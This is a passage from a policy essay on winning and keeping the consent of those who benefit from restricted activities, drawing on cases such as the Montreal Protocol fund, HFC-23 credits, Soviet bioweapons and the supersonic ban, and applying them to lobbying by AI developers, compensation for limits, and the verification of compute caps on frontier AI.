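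Anthropic may expect to gain from regulation. When it backed SB 53, it pointed to the safety policies and reports it already published, and argued that the law would stop rivals from dropping such commitments to get ahead (eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it and the large companies need not invest more. The Senate's text would raise rivals' costs if evaluations would delay OpenAI and Google more than Anthropic.

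But those rivals are also very large companies, and start-ups would be exempt from the duty. The dispute therefore does not resemble established firms joining to shut out newcomers. Anthropic's position also compares well with Honeywell's request for an exclusion, because Anthropic supports frequent outside evaluation of its own models.

The proposal may still fail. A House committee dropped the AI language from its version of the economic development bill (Agency Checklists (2026)). Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, and if they do not finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies with the session (Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

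### Capture that weakens the rules

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, most of them American and none working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three raised the use of regulation against competitors, although public debate about regulatory capture has concentrated on companies that want too much regulation. One of the three doubted that AI companies had such a goal yet, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, as the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year.

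The interviews also covered how companies get their way.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
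| Influence on the media | 7 |

These figures count the opinions of a small sample of experts, most of whom did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The study is more useful for showing where to look for company influence than for measuring it. It does cite a count of lobbyists, which found that industry employed 85 percent of those working on AI in Washington in 2023. It also reports that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private, which resembles BP and Shell's conduct on the carbon cap.

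Developers of open models lobby for weaker rules as well. Two of the experts cited Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied to have the European Union's AI Act exempt Mistral from some requirements. Exempting open models can be good policy, but the companies that would benefit are no less self-interested than those that support licensing.

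More recent American lobbying has both supported and resisted regulation. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules and asked California to align its own with national standards, although Congress had not set any. By September 2026, Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". In Illinois, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the audit law before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Yet that spring they had backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes. OpenAI supported the one that would have limited developers' liability, according to Munis (2026). Such a limit protects a company with a dangerous product directly, without the need to burden its rivals.

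A federal law could also weaken state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would freeze state AI laws for three years while placing new duties on the most powerful developers (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Lehane called their work "a productive step forward". A single national rule would spare companies the cost of complying with several different ones, which is a legitimate reason to want it. But it would also lower the standard if the federal duties were less strict than the evaluations that Massachusetts is considering. OpenAI has opposed those evaluations at state level while saying that it wants independent assessment at federal level.

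OpenAI's endorsements in California are less clear evidence of what it will accept, because they came after the legislature had passed the bills. On 9 September 2026 it announced support for four bills, including two on independent evaluators and auditors, and said it had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed the two on evaluators and auditors the same day, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

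## Compensation and side payments that buy consent

Honeywell expected to profit from limits on HFCs, but most beneficiaries lose money under a restriction, so a government that wants their consent may have to pay them. If the restriction is worth more to the public than it costs the producer, a payment between those two amounts leaves both better off. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021) begin by asking why the losers still block many such reforms.

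A government pays less for a firm's consent if it can credibly threaten a restriction. The invented firm from the start of this account would lose $40 million a year under a rule it helped to write. When it put the chance of an imposed rule at 20 percent, fighting was worth $19 million more than cooperating, so a payment slightly above that would buy its consent. With no threat, the price would rise to $35 million, the $40 million loss minus the $5 million cost of a fight. If the public gains $200 million from the restriction, that gain would far exceed either payment.

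### Why the bargain often fails

A firm offered compensation knows what it would lose and the government does not, so the firm has an incentive to ask for, say, $60 million when it would accept $20 million. An auction can reduce this problem, but only if several owners compete for the payments. In 2020 Germany invited the owners of hard-coal power stations to bid for closure payments. The first round paid about €66,000 per megawatt on average, well below the ceiling of €165,000, because an owner who asked for too much risked having to close later with no payment.

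Payments can also attract people into the hazardous business. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011) models a developer who decides whether to build a polluting plant and a board that then decides whether to pay for cleaning it up. Suppose the developer would earn 8 from the plant without payment, 15 with it, and 10 from some other business. The plant does harm worth 100 without cleanup and 20 with it, while the other business does harm worth 5. The board would like to announce that it will never pay, but once the plant exists, paying reduces the harm from 100 to 20, so the board pays. The developer foresees this and builds the plant, and the public suffers harm of 20 instead of 5.

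Either side may also break its promise later. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem* argues that people in power cannot commit to a bargain because no outside body can enforce it against them. A government may stop paying after the factory is gone, and an owner who keeps the factory may take the money and threaten to restart it. The University of Sussex's *Paying the Piper* raises this problem for proposals to pay countries to leave oil, gas and coal in the ground, since owners could threaten to extract whenever a payment was late. The economist Bård Harstad proposed that countries worried about the climate buy foreign deposits and leave them unused. He told Mongabay (2012) that buyers who feared a later government would seize the deposits could rent them instead. A renter who is cheated can stop paying and loses one period's rent.

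Many people also object to rewarding those who caused the harm. Payments for leaving fuel unburned, for example, would go largely to some of the biggest historic emitters. A legal right to compensation can also discourage governments from acting. CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, reports that governments have held back climate measures because fossil fuel investors brought claims under investment treaties or might bring them.

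### China, India and the price of joining

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is probably the most successful scheme of this kind. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to comply, but it promised financial help only in vague terms, and China and India refused to join.

According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, the governments of China and India thought developed countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it, because those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of its CFCs. China and India had also invested in the chemicals, and by 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. Their consumption was still small, but growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil was on course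 to double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the treaty's delayed timetable.

China mainly wanted to keep growing and exporting. It proposed an international fund in 1989 and asked rich countries to supply the costlier substitutes "free of charge". Its environment agency favoured joining the treaty, partly because running the projects would give the agency money and authority. The treaty had fewer supporters in India. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses that officials did not know how to find, and the environment ministry regarded a phase-out as costly and unpopular. The government also feared depending on foreign companies for chemicals that India could not make, a dependence that critics called green imperialism.

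In June 1990 governments met in London to tighten the treaty and agreed to create the fund. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reports that it was to have as much as $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Of the total, $80 million depended on more countries joining, chiefly China and India. China announced that it would join. A day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to join too, after resisting for several days over access to technology. The final text committed members to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes on favourable terms, but did not oblige companies to give up their patents. China became a member in 1991 and India in 1992.

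The treaty also limited trade with countries that stayed out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes these limits as a way to stop producers from relocating. They extended to goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, which China hoped to export. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 100 and that it values the protection of its own people at 20. It will want at least 80 in compensation to join. If staying out would cost it 50 in lost trade, it will want at least 30.

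Pfluger considers the side payments the main reason both countries joined, but the amounts suggest that the trade limits also mattered a good deal, at least for India. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian account of the treaty's first decade, puts the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion. The additional $80 million for all new members was only about 5% of that, so India must also have given weight to the promise of later money, the trade it would otherwise lose, or both. India may also have overstated the cost, since it had an incentive to do so while negotiating for compensation.

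### Paying "all agreed incremental costs"

The treaty commits the fund to "meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*). An incremental cost is the extra cost that a restriction causes. If a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $300,000 replacing old machines anyway, its incremental cost is $700,000. The fund does not compensate the factory's owner for the profits they had hoped to make from CFCs, nor does it base payments on how much the rest of the world gains.

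Costs must be "agreed", meaning that a committee has to approve each project, which limits inflated claims. The committee has published guidelines on how much it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated, and it excludes the share of a company that belongs to foreign owners. Recipients have complained about this. Development Alternatives reported that by 1997 India had won approval for only about $24 million, and that the definition of incremental cost kept changing in ways that left out many real expenses. Comparing the $24 million with the $1.6 billion is somewhat unfair, because the first figure covers four years of approvals and the second is the cost of the entire phase-out.

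Developing countries at least had a say in these decisions. They hold half the seats on the committee. If the treaty's members cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of how the fund worked out its rules, calls equal voting power almost revolutionary in relations between rich and poor countries. Equal voting power partly addresses Acemoglu's problem, since the donors cannot rewrite the terms on their own, though they can still decline to put in more money.

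The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that from 1991 to 2025 governments pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. The fund has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, which have eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. It paid out less than $8,000 per tonne eliminated, even counting money spent on HFCs, which are not included in that tonnage. China was the largest recipient in the early years and India the second largest, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

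Payers can become less generous, as the fund's latest budget shows. In May 2026 TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's technical advisers, estimated that developing countries would need about $1.3 to $1.8 billion in 2027–2029, mostly for the HFC cuts they had accepted at Kigali. The advisers later lowered this slightly, to between $1.23 and $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). In November the members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new contributions, as the Ozone Secretariat announced. New contributions for the previous three years had been $525.6 million.

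Donors could point to the fund's unspent $335 million, and the secretariat calls the package adequate. But recipients have less bargaining power than they did in 1990, because most have already ratified the Kigali Amendment and donors are no longer paying them to do so.

### Buying out owners

Governments have also paid private owners to give something up, with mixed results.

| Case | Who was paid | Amount | Result |
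|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery, 1833 | Slave owners | £20 million | Slavery ended, after years of forced "apprenticeship" |
| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | Quota owners and growers | About $9.6 billion | Quotas ended, without new health regulation |
| German lignite, 2020 | RWE and LEAG | €4.35 billion | Plants to close by 2038, RWE's by 2030 |
| German nuclear power, 2021 | Four power companies | €2.43 billion | Companies dropped their lawsuits |

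Slavery was a practice, not a technology, but Britain's payment to slave owners shows how much a government can spend on consent. Ministers first proposed a loan of £15 million, and the owners bargained it up to a grant of £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending and roughly 5 percent of national income. They did this even as their position was weakening, after a major revolt in Jamaica and an electoral reform that cost them seats in Parliament. The payment probably brought abolition forward, but it went to the people who had committed the wrong. About 800,000 enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working without pay for their former owners until 1838, which made them bear part of the cost.

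The 2004 tobacco buyout is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it compensated farmers for the end of a limit on production. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had kept prices high by limiting how much tobacco farmers could sell. The quotas were valuable property that owners could rent out. When Congress abolished them in 2004, it paid owners $7 and growers $3 per pound of quota over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies. Health campaigners and growers' groups had supported a package that would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The Senate passed such a package, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the regulatory provisions and kept the buyout. The agency did not gain those powers until 2009. Many small growers left the business after the buyout, but companies could still buy as much tobacco as they wanted.

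Like the termination payments for the supersonic transport, Germany's nuclear payments came too late to buy consent. Angela Merkel's government ordered an early end to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The companies sued, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court found that some of them were entitled to compensation. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, had also brought an international claim for several billion euros. A 2021 settlement gave it about €1.4 billion and ended the litigation. The money still mattered, because an owner who expects compensation after losing has less reason to fight a restriction to the end.

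With lignite, a particularly dirty form of coal, the German government negotiated with the companies before it passed the law. RWE was to receive €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion in return for giving up the right to sue. The payments secured their consent, but the government may have paid too much. In 2022 RWE agreed to leave lignite in 2030, eight years earlier than planned, for no additional compensation. A government that pays for lost profits has to guess what they would have been decades ahead, and the original price may have seemed more reasonable in 2020, before rising carbon prices made RWE's plants less valuable.

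### Dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads. It paid for work such as cutting up missiles and bombers. Officials could check that this work had been done, and no one could return a dismantled bomber to service if relations worsened.

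Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, and in January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, at least $175 million in American dismantling aid, and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996. The weapons were less valuable to Ukraine than their number suggests, because it could not launch the missiles without codes held in Moscow, and keeping the warheads would have isolated it from the countries whose help it needed. Ukraine received the fuel and the aid, but Russia broke the assurances it had given by invading in 2014 and again in 2022.

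### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for some plastics, also produce small amounts of HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Burning the gas is cheap, and under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto climate treaty, companies in developing countries could earn credits for doing so and sell them to polluters in rich countries. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) report in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits, and that the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run.

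A hypothetical factory making 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, with waste HFC-23 equal to 3 percent of that, would earn about 7 million credits a year for destroying the 600 tonnes of HFC-23. At $12 a credit, it would receive $84 million a year and recover the cost of the equipment in about two months. *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, on the campaign website River Resource Hub, put the payment at around 70 times the cost of incineration. Another campaigner, quoted in Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010), said that destroying the waste was two to five times as profitable as selling the HCFC-22.

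By July 2015 the scheme had issued 540 million credits to 19 such projects, about a third of all its credits. Its designers had foreseen some of the danger, so they excluded new factories and capped each plant's credits according to its past output and waste rate. But they announced the scheme in 2003 and used data up to 2004 to set the caps, so managers had time to raise both figures.

The factories' records suggest that they responded to the payments. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and that the crediting rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. EIA (2010), an environmental group, identified two plants whose waste rates rose once credits became available. Chinese and Indian companies denied manipulating their data, according to Scientific American's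 *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters*. Later evidence from Russia makes the denials harder to believe, because every project there that earned credits under a related scheme for destroying HFC-23 or a similar gas increased its waste to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by doing so.

It is less certain whether the credits increased total emissions. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and concluded that the excess credits were probably nearly matched by cuts that earned no credits. The caps stayed fixed while the industry grew, so factories had to burn much of the gas without earning credits. The estimate depends on what the factories would have released without the scheme, and the highest projection of those emissions for developing countries is over 70 percent above the lowest. The study also counts against one part of Calel's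 model. Calel doubted that a board could refuse to pay once a plant existed, but the rule against new factories held.

Even if the effect on the climate was neutral, buyers paid far more than the work cost, and the profits gave the recipients a reason to oppose a cheaper solution. China's government taxed the revenue at 65 percent. When the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed regulating HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, campaigners told Scientific American that China and India were resisting to protect the credits. The European Union stopped accepting the credits after April 2013.

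Calel suggested paying for such projects directly through a multilateral fund, and governments have since adopted this approach. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund covers agreed costs. TEAP estimated that this would require less than $12 million for 2027–2029, including some planning for cuts in HFC production. The hypothetical factory would have earned that much from selling credits in under two months. Paying the cost of destruction instead of the market value of credits removes most of the reason to create extra waste, but it doesn't ensure that factories burn the gas. In November 2026 the treaty's members were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports imply.

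### Who would have to be paid for limits on AI

Investors in the leading AI developers would have the largest claims to compensation. Early in 2026 they valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. A restriction that reduced those values by a tenth would cost shareholders about $123 billion, or 24 times what governments have pledged to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991. Full compensation for ending both businesses would exceed $1.2 trillion. Britain's 1833 payment to slave owners, scaled to the present American economy, would be around $1.5 trillion, so there is a precedent for a sum of this size. But Parliament paid it once, to end slavery, which a mass movement had opposed for decades.

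The necessary payment could be much smaller. A limit on training more capable models would leave developers free to sell the ones they have. If it applied to all developers, it would also save them money, because each spends heavily on new models partly to keep up with the others. The more likely developers think a restriction is, the less they can demand. But their valuations presumably include hopes of much more powerful systems, and investors who paid for those hopes would want compensation. Nobody can calculate that loss the way the Multilateral Fund calculates the cost of new factory equipment.

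Staff would share in any payment to shareholders, since many of them own stock. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. But a payment to the company would not stop staff from leaving to start another one. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion within a year without selling a product. If governments compensated developers for stopping, investors would have a reason to fund more developers, much as Calel's developer builds a plant in order to be paid. Excluding companies founded after a certain date would help, but new research teams are harder to identify than new chemical factories.

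Like China and India in 1990, countries without frontier models have little to give up, but some could later build what others had agreed not to build. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in 2025 that richer countries could offer them resources such as chips, access to finished models, or part of the financial proceeds. Access to models would probably be the cheapest to provide, because serving another user costs little compared with training the model. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had earlier proposed an explicit exchange, "Chips for Peace", in which states that regulated frontier AI and helped prevent its spread would receive a share of the benefits.

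The American government came closest to such an exchange in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule limiting the number of advanced chips most countries could import. A government could double its limit by aligning its export controls and security standards with American ones. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before countries had to comply. It has since made separate deals, and in November 2025 it approved chip sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions cover who gets the chips and how well they are protected, but do not require buyers to limit the capability of their models.

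Other offers don't require restraint. In February 2026 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI, about three times the Multilateral Fund's largest three-year budget. A similar sum tied to compliance might be enough to win the consent of a country with no realistic prospect of training a frontier model, especially if refusing to join meant losing access to chips. It would not persuade China, which has leading developers of its own and would give up economic and military power by stopping. China is most likely to be interested in an equivalent limit on the United States.

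Any country that accepted access in place of its own programme would also have to trust the supplier. The chip rule lasted four months, and in June 2026 American export controls cut off the public's access to two of Anthropic's models for several weeks. Countries that receive money from the Multilateral Fund have half the votes on how it is spent, but no government with advanced chips or models has offered other countries a comparable say over who may use them.

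## Whether acceptance lasts: cheating, loopholes and reversal

A restriction that beneficiaries have accepted can still fail years later. A beneficiary may continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It may switch to a replacement that does a different kind of harm, as chemical companies did when they replaced CFCs with HFCs, which governments later limited through the Kigali Amendment. Or it may get the restriction repealed, as makers of supersonic aircraft are now trying to do in the United States.

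### A secret that people had to reveal

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation had undertaken. In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, it had some forty sites, including a dozen major complexes. About half its staff developed new weapons, and the rest worked on cures and antidotes. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories. Estimates of the total workforce reach about 60,000.

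On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980, but the convention gave it no right to inspect. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, at first thought the meat story plausible. In 1992 he led a team that visited the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

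Outsiders learned about the wider programme mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to American officials that the programme had existed, but Russia later denied it again. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how Soviet leaders made decisions, so their accounts are more reliable about the laboratories than about the leaders' motives.

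One motive seems to have been disbelief that the United States had given up biological weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's view that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American intelligence encouraged this mistake by passing false reports of a secret programme through double agents.

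Mistrust alone does not explain why the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons program. The Soviets also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so the American argument that germ weapons added nothing to a nuclear arsenal applied equally to them. Soviet leaders evidently valued germ weapons more than Nixon's advisers did.

### A gas that accumulates where anyone can measure it

Scientists discovered a violation of the Montreal Protocol without help from any defector. Since 2010 the treaty has banned new production worldwide of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen.

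They worked this out from the total amount in the air. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years, and natural processes remove about 2 percent of it annually, so

yearly change in the atmospheric total = emissions − 2 percent of the total

Suppose the air holds about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about 110,000 tonnes a year. If old foam and equipment leak 55,000 tonnes a year, the total should fall by 55,000 tonnes a year. Another 13,000 tonnes of annual emissions would slow that fall by almost a quarter. Instruments at remote stations can detect such a change after a few years, wherever the gas comes from. In *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, Rigby dates the slowdown to 2013.

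The increase in CFC-11 emissions was about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a northern source, and samples from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia. Stations on islands off South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. In 2019, researchers used weather models to trace the air backwards and estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

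Journalists and environmental investigators found that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government raided factories, and global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the rise.

The atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch told the Associated Press (2018) that continued "rogue production" would threaten the ozone layer's recovery. EFCTC, a trade body for producers of fluorinated gases, replied that emissions continuing at that level would have no significant effect. EFCTC had an interest in reassuring people, and its estimate left out gas still sealed in the new foam. But the violation ended soon enough that the damage was probably small.

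Scientists were able to catch the foam makers by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere because the gas has no natural source, survives for decades and spreads around the world, including to places where they can measure it without anyone's permission. Soviet anthrax production was harder to detect because anthrax occurs naturally, the Soviet Union grew it indoors, and the same equipment can make vaccines. Even after the accident at Sverdlovsk, the evidence was confined to one closed city.

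The two governments also had different reasons to respond. The Chinese government was enforcing its own law against small companies and lost little by closing them. The Soviet government was itself the violator, and it continued for another decade after the United States began accusing it in 1980.

### Repeal of the overland supersonic ban

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. No American company had a supersonic airliner to fly at the time, so for decades the ban cost the industry almost nothing. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. The agency therefore prohibited all such flights faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, except with special permission. It said the ban was meant to protect people from booms and that aircraft might one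 day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. A company that could show its aircraft did this would have a strong case against the ban.

On 10 February 2025 Boom Supersonic, a private American company, demonstrated such a flight with its XB-1 test aircraft. The technique, called Mach cutoff, relies on sound travelling faster in warm air. At cruising altitude, where the air is about −56°C, sound travels at roughly 295 metres per second, compared with 340 near the ground at 15°C. An aircraft flying at 320 metres per second is supersonic at its own altitude but slower than sound at the surface. Its shock wave bends upwards as it descends into warmer air and never reaches the ground. In still air, the technique works up to about

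340 ÷ 295 = Mach 1.15

Winds and temperature can raise or lower this limit, so a pilot needs good information about the atmosphere along the route.

Four months after the flight, on 6 June 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The order set a target of 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. In March, the House of Representatives had passed a bill by voice vote requiring repeal, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA stopped taking comments on 17 August, and the ban was still in force on 25 August, according to DLA Piper (2026).

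The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom's pressure at the surface, set at 0.11 pounds per square foot. The average booms that annoyed Oklahoma City residents in 1964 were ten to fifteen times stronger. If operators can meet this limit, people on the ground would keep nearly all the protection they have now. That made repeal much easier to defend than it would have been in 1971, when supporters of the supersonic transport could only ask people to tolerate the boom or promise to fly slowly over land.

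It is less certain whether airlines can use Mach cutoff every day. Manufacturers told the FAA that it "may be possible" with suitable avionics, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that the proposed standard is based largely on collected data and manufacturers' statements. While preparing the rule, the agency held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. It has left take-off and landing noise, a major complaint in 1970, for a later rule.

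The technique saves far less time than the original SST promised. That aircraft would have flown at almost Mach 3, while ordinary jets cruise at about Mach 0.85. An airline that had bought supersonic aircraft would therefore have a reason to lobby for a looser boom limit. The FAA plans to set a permanent standard later and will consider what is economically reasonable as well as what communities will accept.

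### What makes a restriction hard to undo

A beneficiary is likely to return to a restricted activity when

gain from returning > cost of rebuilding + cost of overcoming defenders of the restriction + (chance of detection × loss if detected)

Detection deters secret violations but doesn't prevent repeal, since a government that repeals a rule has no need to hide. Protection against repeal depends on the cost of rebuilding the technology and on people who would fight to keep the restriction.

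| Restriction | Rebuilding | Who profits from keeping it | Outside detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Two to three years for the main plant | Health agencies that took over the laboratories | Poor | Lasted, apart from a small CIA stock |
| Soviet biological weapons | Not needed, since the capacity remained | Almost nobody | Poor | Secret expansion |
| CFC-11 | Easy for a small factory | Makers of substitutes | Good but slow | Violation found and largely stopped |
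| Supersonic flight over land | Many years to develop an aircraft | No organised industry | Easy, since people hear booms | Lasted over 50 years, repeal now proposed |

The supersonic ban was highly visible, and taking advantage of its repeal required an expensive aircraft, but no company had a commercial interest in defending it. Once a company had spent the money on an aircraft, the main obstacle to repeal was gone. Honeywell, Chemours and equipment makers defended the HFC rules in court but could not prevent the 2026 delay. Lost production capacity gives only limited protection against cheating. DuPont had closed its CFC-11 plants, but small factories could make the gas without DuPont's skill or scale.

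### How long a limit on AI would last

A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would remove very little capacity, because developers would keep their chips to run permitted models and could use them for a forbidden training run. Even a state that had dismantled a data centre could replace it quickly if it still had access to chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites one frontier facility that took about four months to build and recommends four months' notice before a country withdraws from an agreement.

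The gain from withdrawing would also grow, because a compute cap does not stop researchers from finding more efficient training methods. After three years under a cap, a country that withdrew could train a much better model on the same chips than it could have when it joined.

Limits on making new chips would be harder to reverse. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all those chips, and three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory. Governments could monitor or halt production at these few sites, and a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. Existing chips would gradually wear out.

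The few who would profit from keeping a cap include companies that evaluate models or make monitoring equipment, and perhaps a developer whose best permitted model would no longer be replaced by a better one. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax the cap, whether or not the danger had passed. An actor that benefited from the cap might likewise try to keep it after AI had become safe. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end.

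Researchers have studied detection more than any other condition. A large data centre is easier to see than a germ laboratory because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. But its heat leaves no lasting trace in the atmosphere that would reveal forbidden training, so an inspector has to find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

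Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. Of four proposed treaties that specify a cap, two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The times below show how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Chance of escaping notice |
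|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years | High |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Low, unless deliberately hidden |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Low, since hiding it is difficult |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the loosest cap but little to enforce the strictest. But more efficient training would make the loosest cap inadequate. Suppose the computing needed to train a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years, and 10,000 hidden chips could perform that many in under four months.

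The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Records of chip sales also help. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for several very large hidden sites.

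Checking what happens inside known data centres is a separate problem. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. They expect that states could evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

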